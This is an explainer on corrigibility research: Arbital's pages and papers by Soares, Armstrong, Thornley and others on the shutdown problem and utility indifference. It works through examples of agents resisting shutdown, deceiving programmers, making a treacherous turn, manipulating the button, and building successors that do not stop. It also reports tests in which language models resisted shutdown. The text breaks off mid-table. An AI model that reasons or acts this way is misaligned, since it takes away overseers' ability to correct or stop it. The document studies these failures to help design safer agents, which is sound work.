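# Arbital's articles on corrigibility, the shutdown problem and utility indifference

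## Why a goal-directed AI resists correction, and what the pages ask for instead

A corrigible AI system does not interfere when its makers try to correct it, modify it or shut it down. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, would like advanced AI systems to have this property. The simplest case is the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable AI that lets people switch it off even though it cannot work towards its goal once it is off. One proposed answer, utility indifference, is to adjust the AI's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses its off button.

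Much of the early writing on these ideas appeared on Arbital, an explainer wiki that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started as a would-be successor to Wikipedia. The project tried to provide intuitive explanations of mathematics and a better place for online debate, but neither effort succeeded. Too few people would spend the time to write good mathematical explanations, according to the team's post *What's up with Arbital?*. By the time the project ended in 2017, Yudkowsky, one of many contributors, had written about a quarter of a million words for it, mostly on alignment, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025). The LessWrong forum's team published that post when it moved Arbital's public pages to its own site. An older mirror, GreaterWrong, also carries them.

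The corrigibility pages date mostly from 2015 to 2017. *Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016), posted on 28 March 2016 and last changed on 13 February 2017, asks for an AI that suspends itself safely to disk when someone presses a button, and that neither objects to the button nor tries to keep anyone from pressing it. The pages build on a slightly older paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the notion and supplied a formal model of a shutdown button, with proofs. Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were the other two co-authors. The four presented the paper at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015, but it had already circulated as a white paper in 2014, according to a note in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds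 It, Everyone Dies*.

### The argument for resistance

The wiki and the paper both reason about agents with a utility function, a rule U that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent seldom knows exactly what an action will lead to, so it compares actions by their expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

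E[U | a] = sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o)

It then takes the action a with the highest total. Only comparisons between totals matter, so adding 100 to the utility of every outcome doesn't change any choice. Arbital calls an agent that picks its actions this way a consequentialist agent. Saying that the agent "wants" something is shorthand for saying that the calculation favours it.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is to bring someone coffee. It scores an outcome with coffee as 1 and an outcome without coffee as 0. The argument that it would resist shutdown assumes that the agent chooses by predicted outcomes, as above, and knows enough about the world to predict that it won't deliver the coffee if someone presses its off button. It also assumes that shutdown would lower the score, which is true if nobody else is going to fetch the coffee, and that the agent can take at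 least one action that makes a successful shutdown less likely.

An agent can have a reason to disable its shutdown button without valuing its own survival. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent fetching coffee succeeds 95 percent of the time if it stays on, and that there is a 10 percent chance someone presses the button along the way. If it simply runs the errand, its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. If it disables the button first, the delay lowers its success rate to 94 percent, but its expected utility rises to 0.94, so it chooses that plan. It would do the same even if the delay cut its success rate to 86 percent. Arbital's *Utility indifference* makes the same point about an agent that produces smiles or paperclips, which resists shutdown because being off means fewer of them, not because it has a separate wish to live. Almost any goal could replace the coffee in this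 example, so avoiding shutdown is a convergent instrumental strategy, a step that helps with almost any goal.

The same reasoning applies to changing an agent's goal as to shutting it down. Arbital's *Corrigibility* gives the example of altering a stamp-collecting agent so that it collects bottle caps instead. The change would lead to fewer stamps, and the agent's current utility function gives no value to the extra bottle caps, so the agent disfavours the change. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* compares this to a pill that would make you enjoy murder. You wouldn't object after taking it, but you would use your present values to decide whether to take it.

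Telling the agent that its programmers made a mistake does not help. Soares and colleagues observe that an agent maximising U still judges a proposed correction by U, and so rates it poorly, even after learning that its programmers meant to give it a different function, U*. The knowledge may even make things worse, because it gives the agent a reason to hide the discrepancy from the programmers or to persuade them that they preferred U all along. In what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", the agent pursues U* until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, then goes back to U.

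Programmers can add a routine that suspends an agent at the press of a button, whatever its goals. This works with simple programs but fails once the agent can edit its own code. Arbital explains the failure using reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would leave its code unchanged when able to rewrite it. Suppose a program P is good at finding ways to make paperclips and contains an explicit statement of that goal. P has no reason to change itself. A programmer then adds a shutdown routine, which turns P into P′. P′ still searches for ways to make paperclips, and if the search models the new routine correctly, it will find that a version without the routine makes more of them. Deleting the routine therefore counts as a way to make more paperclips, and hiding the deletion from the programmers may too.

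The code of P′ no longer fits the goal written inside it, so the designers have to change the goal as well. They need a utility function under which the agent calculates that the best program is one that shuts down when someone presses the button. An agent with that utility function would keep the shutdown routine, and would write one if its code had none.

### How far the argument reaches

All of this holds "by default", for agents that meet the premises. Soares and colleagues say that it is easy to make weak systems stop on command, and that the problem arises only when a system has enough autonomy and intelligence to consider alternatives such as disabling the shutdown code, manipulating the programmers or building successors without a shutdown button.

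The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) raises a deeper objection, about what the agent values, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He accepts that staying on helps with a wide range of goals considered one at a time, but denies that much follows about an agent with many goals at once. One of those goals may be to respect human wishes, which can conflict with self-preservation, so the argument needs extra premises about which goals the agent has and how much weight each carries. He adds that using the argument to predict an existential catastrophe requires still more premises. Disobedience need not lead to serious harm (his dog often disobeys him but will not eat him), and a catastrophe would frustrate many of the goals an agent might have.

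Thorstad is right about the logic. A utility function can give weight to obedience, and enough weight would make the coffee calculation favor obeying. Soares and colleagues' best reply is that people need to correct an AI precisely when they have got its utility function wrong, and then they can hardly rely on having got the weight on obedience right. The strength of this reply depends on whether mistakes elsewhere in the utility function tend to come with mistakes in that weight, which neither side has shown. The catastrophe premise matters less here, because Arbital's basic argument predicts resistance, and even resistance over a cup of coffee would support it.

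Language models fit the premises only loosely, because nobody writes a utility function into them. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* therefore restates the argument in terms of ability, as a prediction about what training produces. Solving hard problems means finding ways around unforeseen obstacles, and the programmers' constraints are also obstacles.

Tests so far give mixed support to the idea that a goal-directed AI resists correction. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) attributed such results to conflicting instructions, since Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs once the prompt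 ranked shutdown above the task. One commenter objected that a model may still reason that staying on serves its task, and merely give explicit orders more weight. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues sent seven newer models a total of 63,000 verifiable stop requests during software work. Non-compliance ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 percent across three sets of tasks, and the worst result for any one model was 11.7 percent. The models' stated reasons included doubts about the request and unfinished work. Two DeepSeek models did worse in other tests. One resisted in 39 percent of Fangcun AI's trials, but in only 2 percent when told to allow shutdown, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The other resisted in 40 percent of relevant cases, or 12 percent with guardrails, in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*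 (2026), which cautions that the model often showed signs of recognising the test.

### Two definitions of corrigibility

What would it take for an agent to be free of these incentives? Arbital sets four conditions:

1. The agent has no preference for interfering, and is under no instrumental pressure to interfere, when programmers or operators try to modify it, impede it or halt it.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its operators, especially about properties that might lead them to modify it.
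3. It does not try to obscure its thought processes from them.
4. It is motivated to keep the larger system corrigible when it modifies itself, builds sub-agents or hands part of its thinking to external systems. Alternatively, it has no preference for doing any of those things.

The list in the 2015 paper also has four items, and two of them match closely: a ban on manipulation and deception, and a duty to preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system, which means building new agents only if they are corrigible too. The list has no separate item about hidden thought processes. Soares and colleagues want the agent at least to tolerate the programmers shutting it down or modifying it, and preferably to help them. They also want it to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least to tell the programmers about the breakage.

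Arbital moves repair and assistance into an optional "stronger form" of corrigibility, where the agent would rebuild a destroyed shutdown button or positively prefer not to modify itself in ways that could make it incorrigible. The page leaves this out of the main specification because people might not want an AI actively trying to help them shut it down, and might prefer it to be passive. It does not elaborate, but a footnote in the paper by Soares and colleagues suggests what could go wrong. An agent that had to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down. An agent can pursue a goal about its button too hard, like any other goal, and a passive agent avoids this because it has no such goal. But a passive agent would leave a broken button broken until a person noticed, so the paper's milder option of having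 the agent report the fault looks like the better compromise.

Arbital's first condition is also stricter than the paper's in one respect, because it requires that the agent be under no pressure to resist correction. The paper's counterpart requires the agent to tolerate correction, which it could do even if all its calculations favoured resistance, so long as something held it back.

### Why penalties for deception fail

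As a quick fix, designers might keep the utility function and subtract a large penalty whenever the agent deceives or manipulates anyone. They would then have to define deception, and the agent would look for ways around the definition. Suppose the agent gains 10 points if the programmers hold a false belief, and loses 100 for any act that matches the definition. Outright lying scores minus 90 and honesty scores 0. But if the agent can produce the same belief indirectly, in a way the definition doesn't cover, and the extra effort uses up one point, it scores 9. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. When an agent has strong reason to bring something about and one route is blocked, it takes the closest route still open.

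A penalty might be enough for a system too weak to find gaps in the definition of what is penalized, but the agents at issue may be cleverer than the people who wrote that definition. Even if the definition had no gaps, the agent would still be searching for profitable ways to mislead its programmers. Soares and colleagues hold that it is already a mistake to build a machine that looks for ways to harm its builders, even if the builders expect it to find none. They add that nobody fixes a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They are nearly as doubtful about making the agent uncertain of its own utility function.

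### A goal of shutting down safely

The remaining option is to give the agent a different goal. Yudkowsky divides the shutdown problem into two parts. The first is to find a shutdown utility function, U_S, that the agent would actually maximize by suspending itself safely. The second, called the switch problem, is to combine U_S with the normal utility function, U_N, so that pressing the button decides which one the agent follows, and the agent has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Arbital's *Shutdown problem* also lists harder versions, in which the AI restores a damaged switch and safely aborts any plans in progress.

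U_S is harder to specify than it sounds. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* first excludes trivial answers such as a rock, which does nothing harmful under any utility function. U_S has to make a generally intelligent agent switch itself off and do nothing else, where the same agent would make paperclips if given a paperclip utility function. U_S should also be "omni-safe", meaning that it works even for an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked.

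The shutdown utility function, U_S, has to rank harmless shutdown above everything else. Giving every outcome the same utility would not ensure that the agent does nothing. Every action would tie for the highest expected utility, so maximizing expected utility would no longer determine what the agent does. Its internal systems would keep running, and the resulting behaviour might well be coherent and harmful.

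Suppose U_S gives 1 if the agent is off for good and 0 otherwise. After the agent powers down, there is a small chance that an accident or a curious technician will start it up again. If switching off gives a 99.99 percent chance of staying off, and first building a machine to guard the switch gives 99.9999 percent, the second plan has the higher expected utility. Any harm the guard does to the rest of the world doesn't lower U_S, and the agent can always raise the probability a little more. In Arbital's version, a sub-agent eventually assimilates all the matter in the universe to make absolutely sure that the original AI never comes back on.

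A reader's comment on that page proposes a cut-off, under which the goal counts as met once the chance of the power-off routine running exceeds 99.999 percent. The AI then gains nothing by raising the chance further. But the commenter concedes that an AI might get round the cut-off by copying itself, which is why Yudkowsky's statement of the problem rules out hidden copies that carry on with the old goal. The cut-off also brings back the tie, because all plans that exceed it are equally good, including the one with the guard machine. A working U_S would have to count side effects, so Arbital files the problem under "low impact", the wider open problem of getting an AI to carry out a task while changing as little else as possible.

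Even the meaning of "off" is unclear for an agent in the middle of a job. "Corrigibility" (2015) gives the example of an AI that receives a shutdown signal after it has begun to put up a building. If it lets go of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of it must stay active for hours or days, and it could satisfy an instruction to dispose of dangerous materials in ways that defeat the instruction's purpose. Arbital would prefer an "abort" utility function that winds up all plans with little impact and suspends the AI with its log files intact, but considers this even harder and recommends starting with plain shutdown. "Corrigibility" assumes that the programmers already have a suitable shutdown utility function, U_S, so that it can study the switch separately, and admits that this assumption is unrealistic.

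## The shutdown button and utility indifference

The switch problem is how to combine the normal utility function, U_N, with the shutdown utility function, U_S, without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires the agent to prefer keeping the button and the mechanism that switches its goal, even if it can rewrite its own code.

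The shutdown problem is deliberately small. Soares and colleagues use it as a model of correction in general and don't expect anyone to fit such buttons to real agents. Arbital also treats it as the simplest case of learning values from observation. A press gives the agent one yes-or-no fact about what people want, and the agent should act on that fact without tampering with it. In a part of their book's online supplement reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares say they wish they had called it something like the "preference-learning problem".

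### A model with three steps

Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to three steps. The agent takes an action, a1, observes the result, including whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action, a2, such as carrying on or shutting down. The agent has probabilities for what it will observe after each possible a1, so it can tell how each one affects the chance of a press. It chooses a2 to maximize its utility given a1 and the observation, and it chooses a1 to maximize expected utility, allowing for how it will choose a2.

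The programmers supply U_S and U_N, the latter being a first attempt at stating their goals, which they do not trust. They want a combined utility function, U, that meets five requirements:

1. U gives the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
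4. U favours building sub-agents and successors only if those obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The obvious candidate for U equals U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does. This removes the agent's reason to delete its shutdown routine, because the agent scores outcomes after a press by U_S, and deletion would lower that score. But it also lets the agent compare the utility it can get with and without a press.

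Suppose that U_S gives c points for shutting down after a press and fewer for anything else. The size of c wouldn't affect an agent whose only goal was U_S, but it matters once U_S is combined with U_N. In the example below, the normal first action scores 10 under U_N and leaves a 50% chance of a press. The agent can also resist, perhaps by deceiving the programmers, or provoke them into pressing. It loses a point for either kind of manipulation.

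| First action | Utility if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Resist | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

The agent prefers resisting to the normal action if c is below 7.75, and prefers provoking a press to the normal action if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that for any action that gives up some utility to make a press less likely, there is a value of c below which the agent prefers that action (Theorem 1). For any action that gives up some utility to make a press more likely, there is a value above which the agent prefers it (Theorem 2). Too high a value may be very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm to get the programmers to press it.

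The agent behaves well when c is between 7.75 and 10.25, but only because manipulation loses it a whole point. If it lost only a tenth of a point, the safe range would be 9.775 to 10.025. As the loss shrinks towards zero, the range narrows towards 10, the most the agent can get under U_N. The programmers can set c to 10 in a toy example, but in practice they would have to predict the best plan of a system that may be cleverer than they are, and the right value would keep changing. If the agent won the lottery, it could achieve more under U_N and would start to resist shutdown. After a bad setback, it would prefer the button to be pressed.

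The difficulty extends beyond this model. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about agents that meet a few conditions which look harmless. The theorems suggest that such agents will often interfere with their off button, either to keep people from pressing it or to get it pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

### Making the agent indifferent

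Armstrong had already proposed a remedy in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). He imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint of defection. By default the AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before defecting. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would probably leave them alone, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

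The designers could try giving the explosion the same utility as a successful defection. For that they would need to know the utility of defection, and if they knew it, they would set it to zero or minus infinity instead. Armstrong's method avoids the need to know. The detonator acts through a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement. Almost always X comes out as 1 and the explosives go off, but very rarely it comes out as 0 and nothing happens. The method groups together all possible worlds that have the same history up to X, and within each group it changes the utility of the worlds where X = 1:

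new utility = old utility − average utility if X = 1 + average utility if X = 0

If a history leads to an average of 8 points when the AI survives and 1 point when an explosion destroys it, utility indifference adds 7 points to every outcome of that history with an explosion. Both cases now average 8, so the chance of an explosion no longer affects what the AI does beforehand.

Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement because its probability stays constant and the AI cannot predict the result. If the AI became sure that X would be 1, it would have to average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. He also admits that people probably can't sort the worlds into groups themselves, and that leaving this to the AI could be dangerous. An AI that improves itself might keep the adjustment but undermine it, for instance by raising the utility of defection in worlds where X never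 occurs.

Making an AI indifferent to one device does not make it indifferent to other countermeasures. In a LessWrong discussion, a commenter pointed out that the person with the detonator might also telephone the power plant, so the AI would still have reason to look cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong accepted that the explosives might make little difference, though he thought the AI might spend time neutralizing the other countermeasures first.

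### The correction term

Soares and colleagues adapt the method to their three-step model, but they apply it to the button press itself, with no chance event in between. They leave U_N as it is when nobody presses the button. After a press, the agent's utility is U_S plus a correction, f, that depends on its first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

Here E[U_N | no press; a1] is the utility the agent expects under U_N if it takes a1 and the button isn't pressed. Adding this term makes up for what the agent loses through a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. Subtracting E[U_S | press; a1] removes the utility it would expect under U_S after a press, so it has no reason to cause one either. When the agent chooses a2, f is already fixed, so it adds the same number to every option and doesn't change which one is best. The agent therefore follows U_S after a press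 and shuts down.

To see what happens to the first action, take the two cases in turn. Without a press, the agent expects E[U_N | no press; a1]. With a press, it expects

E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1]

because the two U_S terms cancel. Both cases have the same expected utility, so it makes no difference how likely each one is:

E[U; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1]

Until it observes the button, the agent therefore acts exactly like a U_N agent that is certain nobody will press the button, even though it may predict presses very accurately. In the example above, the normal action now scores 10 and both kinds of manipulation score 9, whatever the value of c.

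Arbital has a different version of the correction, an offset called θ, which it also adds to U_S after a press:

θ = max E[U_N | a] − max E[U_S | a]

θ is the best expected result available under U_N minus the best available under U_S, whereas f depends on what the agent expects after one particular action, with and without a press. The page presents θ as the proposal in Armstrong's report, but θ leaves out the chance event and the matching histories, both of which turn out to be important.

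Yudkowsky and Fallenstein object that when an agent makes a series of decisions, θ can make it disapprove of how its later self will decide. Suppose the best results are 10 under U_N and 6 under U_S, so that θ is 4. If a setback cuts the best result under U_N to 5, the new θ is −1. Judging by its present θ, the agent scores shutdown after the setback as 6 + 4 = 10 and carrying on as 5, so it would want the button pressed. Its later self, using the new θ, would score both at 5 and be indifferent.

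The designers can avoid this inconsistency by writing the future values of θ into the utility function. But suppose the agent then ruins its own ability to shut down, and the best result under U_S falls from 6 to 1. θ rises from 4 to 9, so the total is still 10. The agent loses no utility from the damage, and it behaves as though U_N were its whole utility function. Arbital's moral is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The 2015 paper's f contains the same negative sign and also adjusts to the agent's first action, so it has the same weakness.

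### Successors that do not shut down

Soares and colleagues illustrate this weakness with an agent that is about to start a construction project and will write the software for the heavy machinery. It could program the machines to halt safely when someone presses the button. Suppose this extra programming lowers the project's value under U_N from 10 to 9.99. Without it, the machines would keep running after a press, which has a value of minus 1,000 under U_S, compared with 0 for a safe halt.

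The agent leaves the programming out. Its correction f becomes 10 + 1,000, or 1,010, which exactly offsets the disaster, so it expects 10 points whether or not anyone presses the button. With the safe software it would expect 9.99. Theorem 6 generalizes the example: the agent accepts any loss under U_S, however large, for any gain under U_N, however small. It has no incentive to remove its shutdown behaviour for its own sake, but it won't accept any loss under U_N to pass that behaviour on. Since almost any safeguard takes some time or computing power, this is enough to break the fourth requirement.

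The failure is partly due to the fifth requirement. A true U_N maximizer would take the extra hundredth of a point, so an agent that gives it up to keep its machines stoppable is no longer maximizing U_N. Soares and colleagues leave open how much the agent should be willing to give up. They expect the failure to be hard to fix because it comes from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent.

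### Managing the news

The agent can also exploit the condition "no press" in the formula. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss that is worth 10 points under U_N if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Now the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so

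E[U_N | no press; build the arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and the agent then shuts down, but it counts that outcome as worth 10 points too. Similarly, the agent could score buying a lottery ticket as a certain win, however poor the odds, by arranging for the button to be pressed after every losing draw.

This is called managing the news. The agent acts so that an unpressed button would be good news, without making the good result any more likely. The philosopher David Lewis used the phrase to criticize evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one would expect on learning that one had done it. Soares and colleagues think some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but they do not work one out.

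A mechanical arm that presses a button is fairly harmless. But an agent without access to its button could commit itself to destructive behaviour after every disappointment, so that the programmers would press the button. The agent also has an incentive to prevent a press that would follow good news. If the programmers would shut it down on seeing it receive something that the flawed U_N scores very highly, the agent would have reason to change the programmers.

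The lottery version of the objection is older than the paper. In the LessWrong discussion of Armstrong's idea, a commenter imagined being indifferent to dying and being offered a ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning 99 points and a 99 percent chance of losing 1 point. On average the ticket is worth nothing. But if the commenter arranges to die after losing, they survive only in worlds where they win. Indifference then assigns the same 99 points to the worlds where they die, so the plan looks excellent. After losing, they would have no reason to go through with dying, so they would have to commit to it beforehand.

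Armstrong replied that his adjustment compares the two results of one quantum event, in worlds that share the same history up to that event, rather than comparing dying with surviving in general. The losing player can only set off the detonator. By then the player has already lost the lottery, whether the explosives go off, as they usually do, or fail. The adjustment therefore gives dying the same value as surviving as a loser. The commenter agreed and withdrew the objection.

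An ordinary button lacks this protection. People press it because of what they have seen, and the agent can influence what they see, so worlds where it is pressed and worlds where it isn't can have very different histories. The 2015 paper compares these worlds anyway, so the agent gets credit for a coin that didn't land heads.

### What Armstrong's 2015 version fixes

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, puts the chance event back. Pressing the button sends a signal along a wire, and somewhere on the way a random event almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. When the signal arrives, the agent changes from utility function u to utility function v, with a correction (apart from constants left over from earlier changes):

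new utility = v − E(v | signal gets through) + E(u | signal blocked)

With U_N as u and U_S as v, this looks much like the paper's formula, except that the last term refers to cases where the signal was sent but blocked, instead of cases where nobody pressed the button. In the coin example, if the arm presses the button after tails, the coin is still tails when the signal fails, so the compensation is 0 instead of 10 and the agent gains nothing by building the arm. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on u before the change and purely on v after it, and gains no utility from blocking or encouraging the change.

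Theorem 6 remains a problem for Armstrong's version, because his formula also subtracts the expected value of v, so any damage to v cancels out as before. Soares and colleagues, however, remark that his version avoids the problem. Armstrong writes that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now, and calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", though perhaps an undesirable one. He acknowledges in a note that the agent might not preserve the mechanism for updating its values, or might build sub-agents without it, and suggests that a small tweak could help. He also warns that an indifferent AI might dismantle the button for raw materials, so designers would need to combine indifference with more active measures.

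The agent also acts as if the signal will never get through, which makes it easy to exploit. Suppose the agent arranges for the button to be pressed and offers a bet in which it hands over everything it owns if the signal gets through and receives ten times as much if the signal fails. Anyone who knows the odds should accept. The agent counts the bet as a sure win and almost certainly loses everything. Such bets also give it a reason to cause a press. If it could influence the random event, it could reuse the lottery trick by making sure that the signal fails only when its ticket wins.

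Accounts differ on whether any version of indifference solves the switch problem. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, MIRI held workshops on it, with an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist among the participants, and nobody came up with a really good idea. Koen Holtman, who works on AI policy, regards the 2015 paper's design as a failed attempt but considers a 2017 design by Armstrong and colleagues correct.

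A reader of MIRI's account also thought the narrow problem was solved, and illustrated it with an example. Bob is hurrying across London to Tower Bridge, where he will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that redirects him to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, his reward goes up by £10 to cover the difference. Because the adjustment is based on where he actually is, Bob can't profit from linking a press to bad luck, and he has no reason to interfere with the button. But he also won't give up even one minute to prepare for a press by taking a route that passes near both places.

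## Fixed probabilities, stable actions and interruptible learners

The correction term subtracts the utility the agent expects under U_S, which lets the agent ignore any damage it does there. A simpler scheme leaves both utility functions alone and fixes how much each one counts. Before anyone has pressed the button, the agent scores an action a as

0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a]

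whatever the real chance of a press. Arbital calls this naive utility mixing. The agent behaves as if the chance of a press were stuck at 25 percent, so it gains nothing just by making a press more or less likely.

Mixing also works for the construction project, where the correction term failed. With software that halts the machines safely, the project scores 0.75 × 9.99 + 0.25 × 0, or about 7.49. Without that software, it scores 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 1,000, or −242.5. The agent now writes the safe software, because there is no correction term to cancel the loss under U_S.

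But the formula still conditions on whether the button is pressed, and the agent can influence what else is true in each case. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting the Earth, and a hit would lower U_N by 100 points and leave U_S unchanged. If the agent does nothing, it scores 0.75 × 0.99 × (−100), or −74.25. It could instead take control of the button and commit to pressing it exactly when the asteroid hits. The button then stays unpressed only if the asteroid misses, so the U_N term is 0. The U_S term is also 0, because a hit doesn't affect U_S. The plan therefore scores 0 without making anyone safer.

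This is managing the news again. Arbital says the agent treats the button as an "outcome pump", a device that makes unlikely events likely. The agent would also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75 percent chance of winning. Mixing does avoid a cruder mistake, in which an agent with the uncorrected combination of U_N and U_S wants a press because U_S doesn't penalize asteroids. Under mixing, making a press likelier without linking it to the asteroid leaves the score at −74.25. Arbital also has a more general worry that treating one probability as fixed, which is an ad hoc exception to the usual calculation, could disrupt the way the agent updates its beliefs or keeps its decisions consistent over time.

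Arbital's *Corrigibility* page calls this scheme utility indifference and describes it as the current state of the art. A reader corrects this in a comment on the page, writing that an indifferent agent behaves as if it were certain that the button won't do anything, perhaps because it is confident of how a quantum coin will land, and so doesn't bother to remove the button or preserve it. That fits Armstrong's designs, which are different from mixing.

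### Stable actions

The figure of 25 percent is arbitrary. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered using the real probability of a press, but holding it fixed while the agent compares its options. They looked for a stable action, one that comes out best under the very probabilities that it brings about. In symbols, a₀ is stable if no action a scores higher than a₀ itself on

P(no press | a₀) × E[U_N | no press; a] + P(press | a₀) × E[U_S | press; a]

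Arbital begins with this evidential version, in which the agent treats a press as evidence about the world. The asteroid example shows that a stable action may not exist. Suppose a strike scores −100 under both utility functions, and the chance of a press starts at 10 percent. Pressing exactly when the asteroid strikes scores −10, far better than the −99 for doing nothing. But an agent that adopts this plan will press with 99 percent probability, and at that probability the plan scores −99. Pressing exactly when the asteroid misses would now score −1. If the agent switches to that plan, the chance of a press falls to 1 percent, and pressing when the asteroid strikes looks best again.

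A cleverer action wouldn't break the cycle. The agent can't move the asteroid, so every action scores −99 when weighted by the true chance of a press given that action. But with any weights, one of the two plans scores −50 or better.

If U_S ignores the strike, pressing exactly when the asteroid strikes is a stable action, but a bad one. It scores 0 under any weights, and no action can score higher, so the agent settles on it. The asteroid is then as likely to hit as before.

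Olah and Taylor's actual proposal replaces evidence with causal intervention, in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent imagines the button being set to "pressed" or "unpressed" from outside, independently of its usual causes. The agent learns nothing about the asteroid from imagining an unpressed button, so it no longer gains by linking the two. Armstrong's wire that very occasionally fails does something similar with hardware.

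Arbital had not worked out how such an agent would behave, but suggested that it might assign the actual world a very low or zero probability, because it could no longer account for the real correlation between the button and everything else. Suppose that operators press the button if and only if there is a fire, which happens on 1 percent of days. An agent that treats the two as independent gives "fire and press" a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. When it plans for fires, it plans almost entirely for ones in which nobody presses the button, which never happen.

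### Why complete preferences get in the way

Thornley uses three theorems to identify the assumptions that make it hard for an agent to stay neutral about shutdown, so that designers can look for one to drop. An important assumption is completeness, which means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Exact indifference is easily lost, because slightly improving either option makes the agent prefer it.

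Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Its life can be short or long, and it finds between 0 and 5 facts in either case. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and an agent with complete and consistent preferences can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

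Another theorem connects these preferences to behaviour. If the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers, and doesn't mind manipulating the button as such, it will try to prevent or cause a press whenever it can do so without giving anything up. The remaining theorem covers cases where manipulation requires a sacrifice. A patient agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it values a day without discoveries no more than being off, it will also give up 50 facts today to avoid a shutdown that would stop it discovering the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

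Designers could train the agent to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley doubts this could give much assurance, because nobody could tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion or just a list of forbidden tricks, or whether the aversion would hold when manipulation was unusually tempting. He dropped completeness instead.

### Preferences only between equally long lives

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to shutdown. He calls this condition POST. An agent that lacks a preference between two options, in this sense, chooses between them at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain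 mint. This pattern is ordinary, but no single scale of utilities can represent it. A POST agent shows an extreme form of the pattern, because no improvement, however large, makes it prefer a long life to a short one.

Thornley argues that this doesn't produce an agent that tosses a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Whatever a competent agent does, it assigns some probability to every length of life, so resisting only changes the odds. He then adds a condition that he expects competent agents to meet anyway. They don't give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes when they have no preference among those outcomes. For example, a customer who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the ice cream seller to favour one. From these conditions Thornley proves that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths of life.

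In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown, or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

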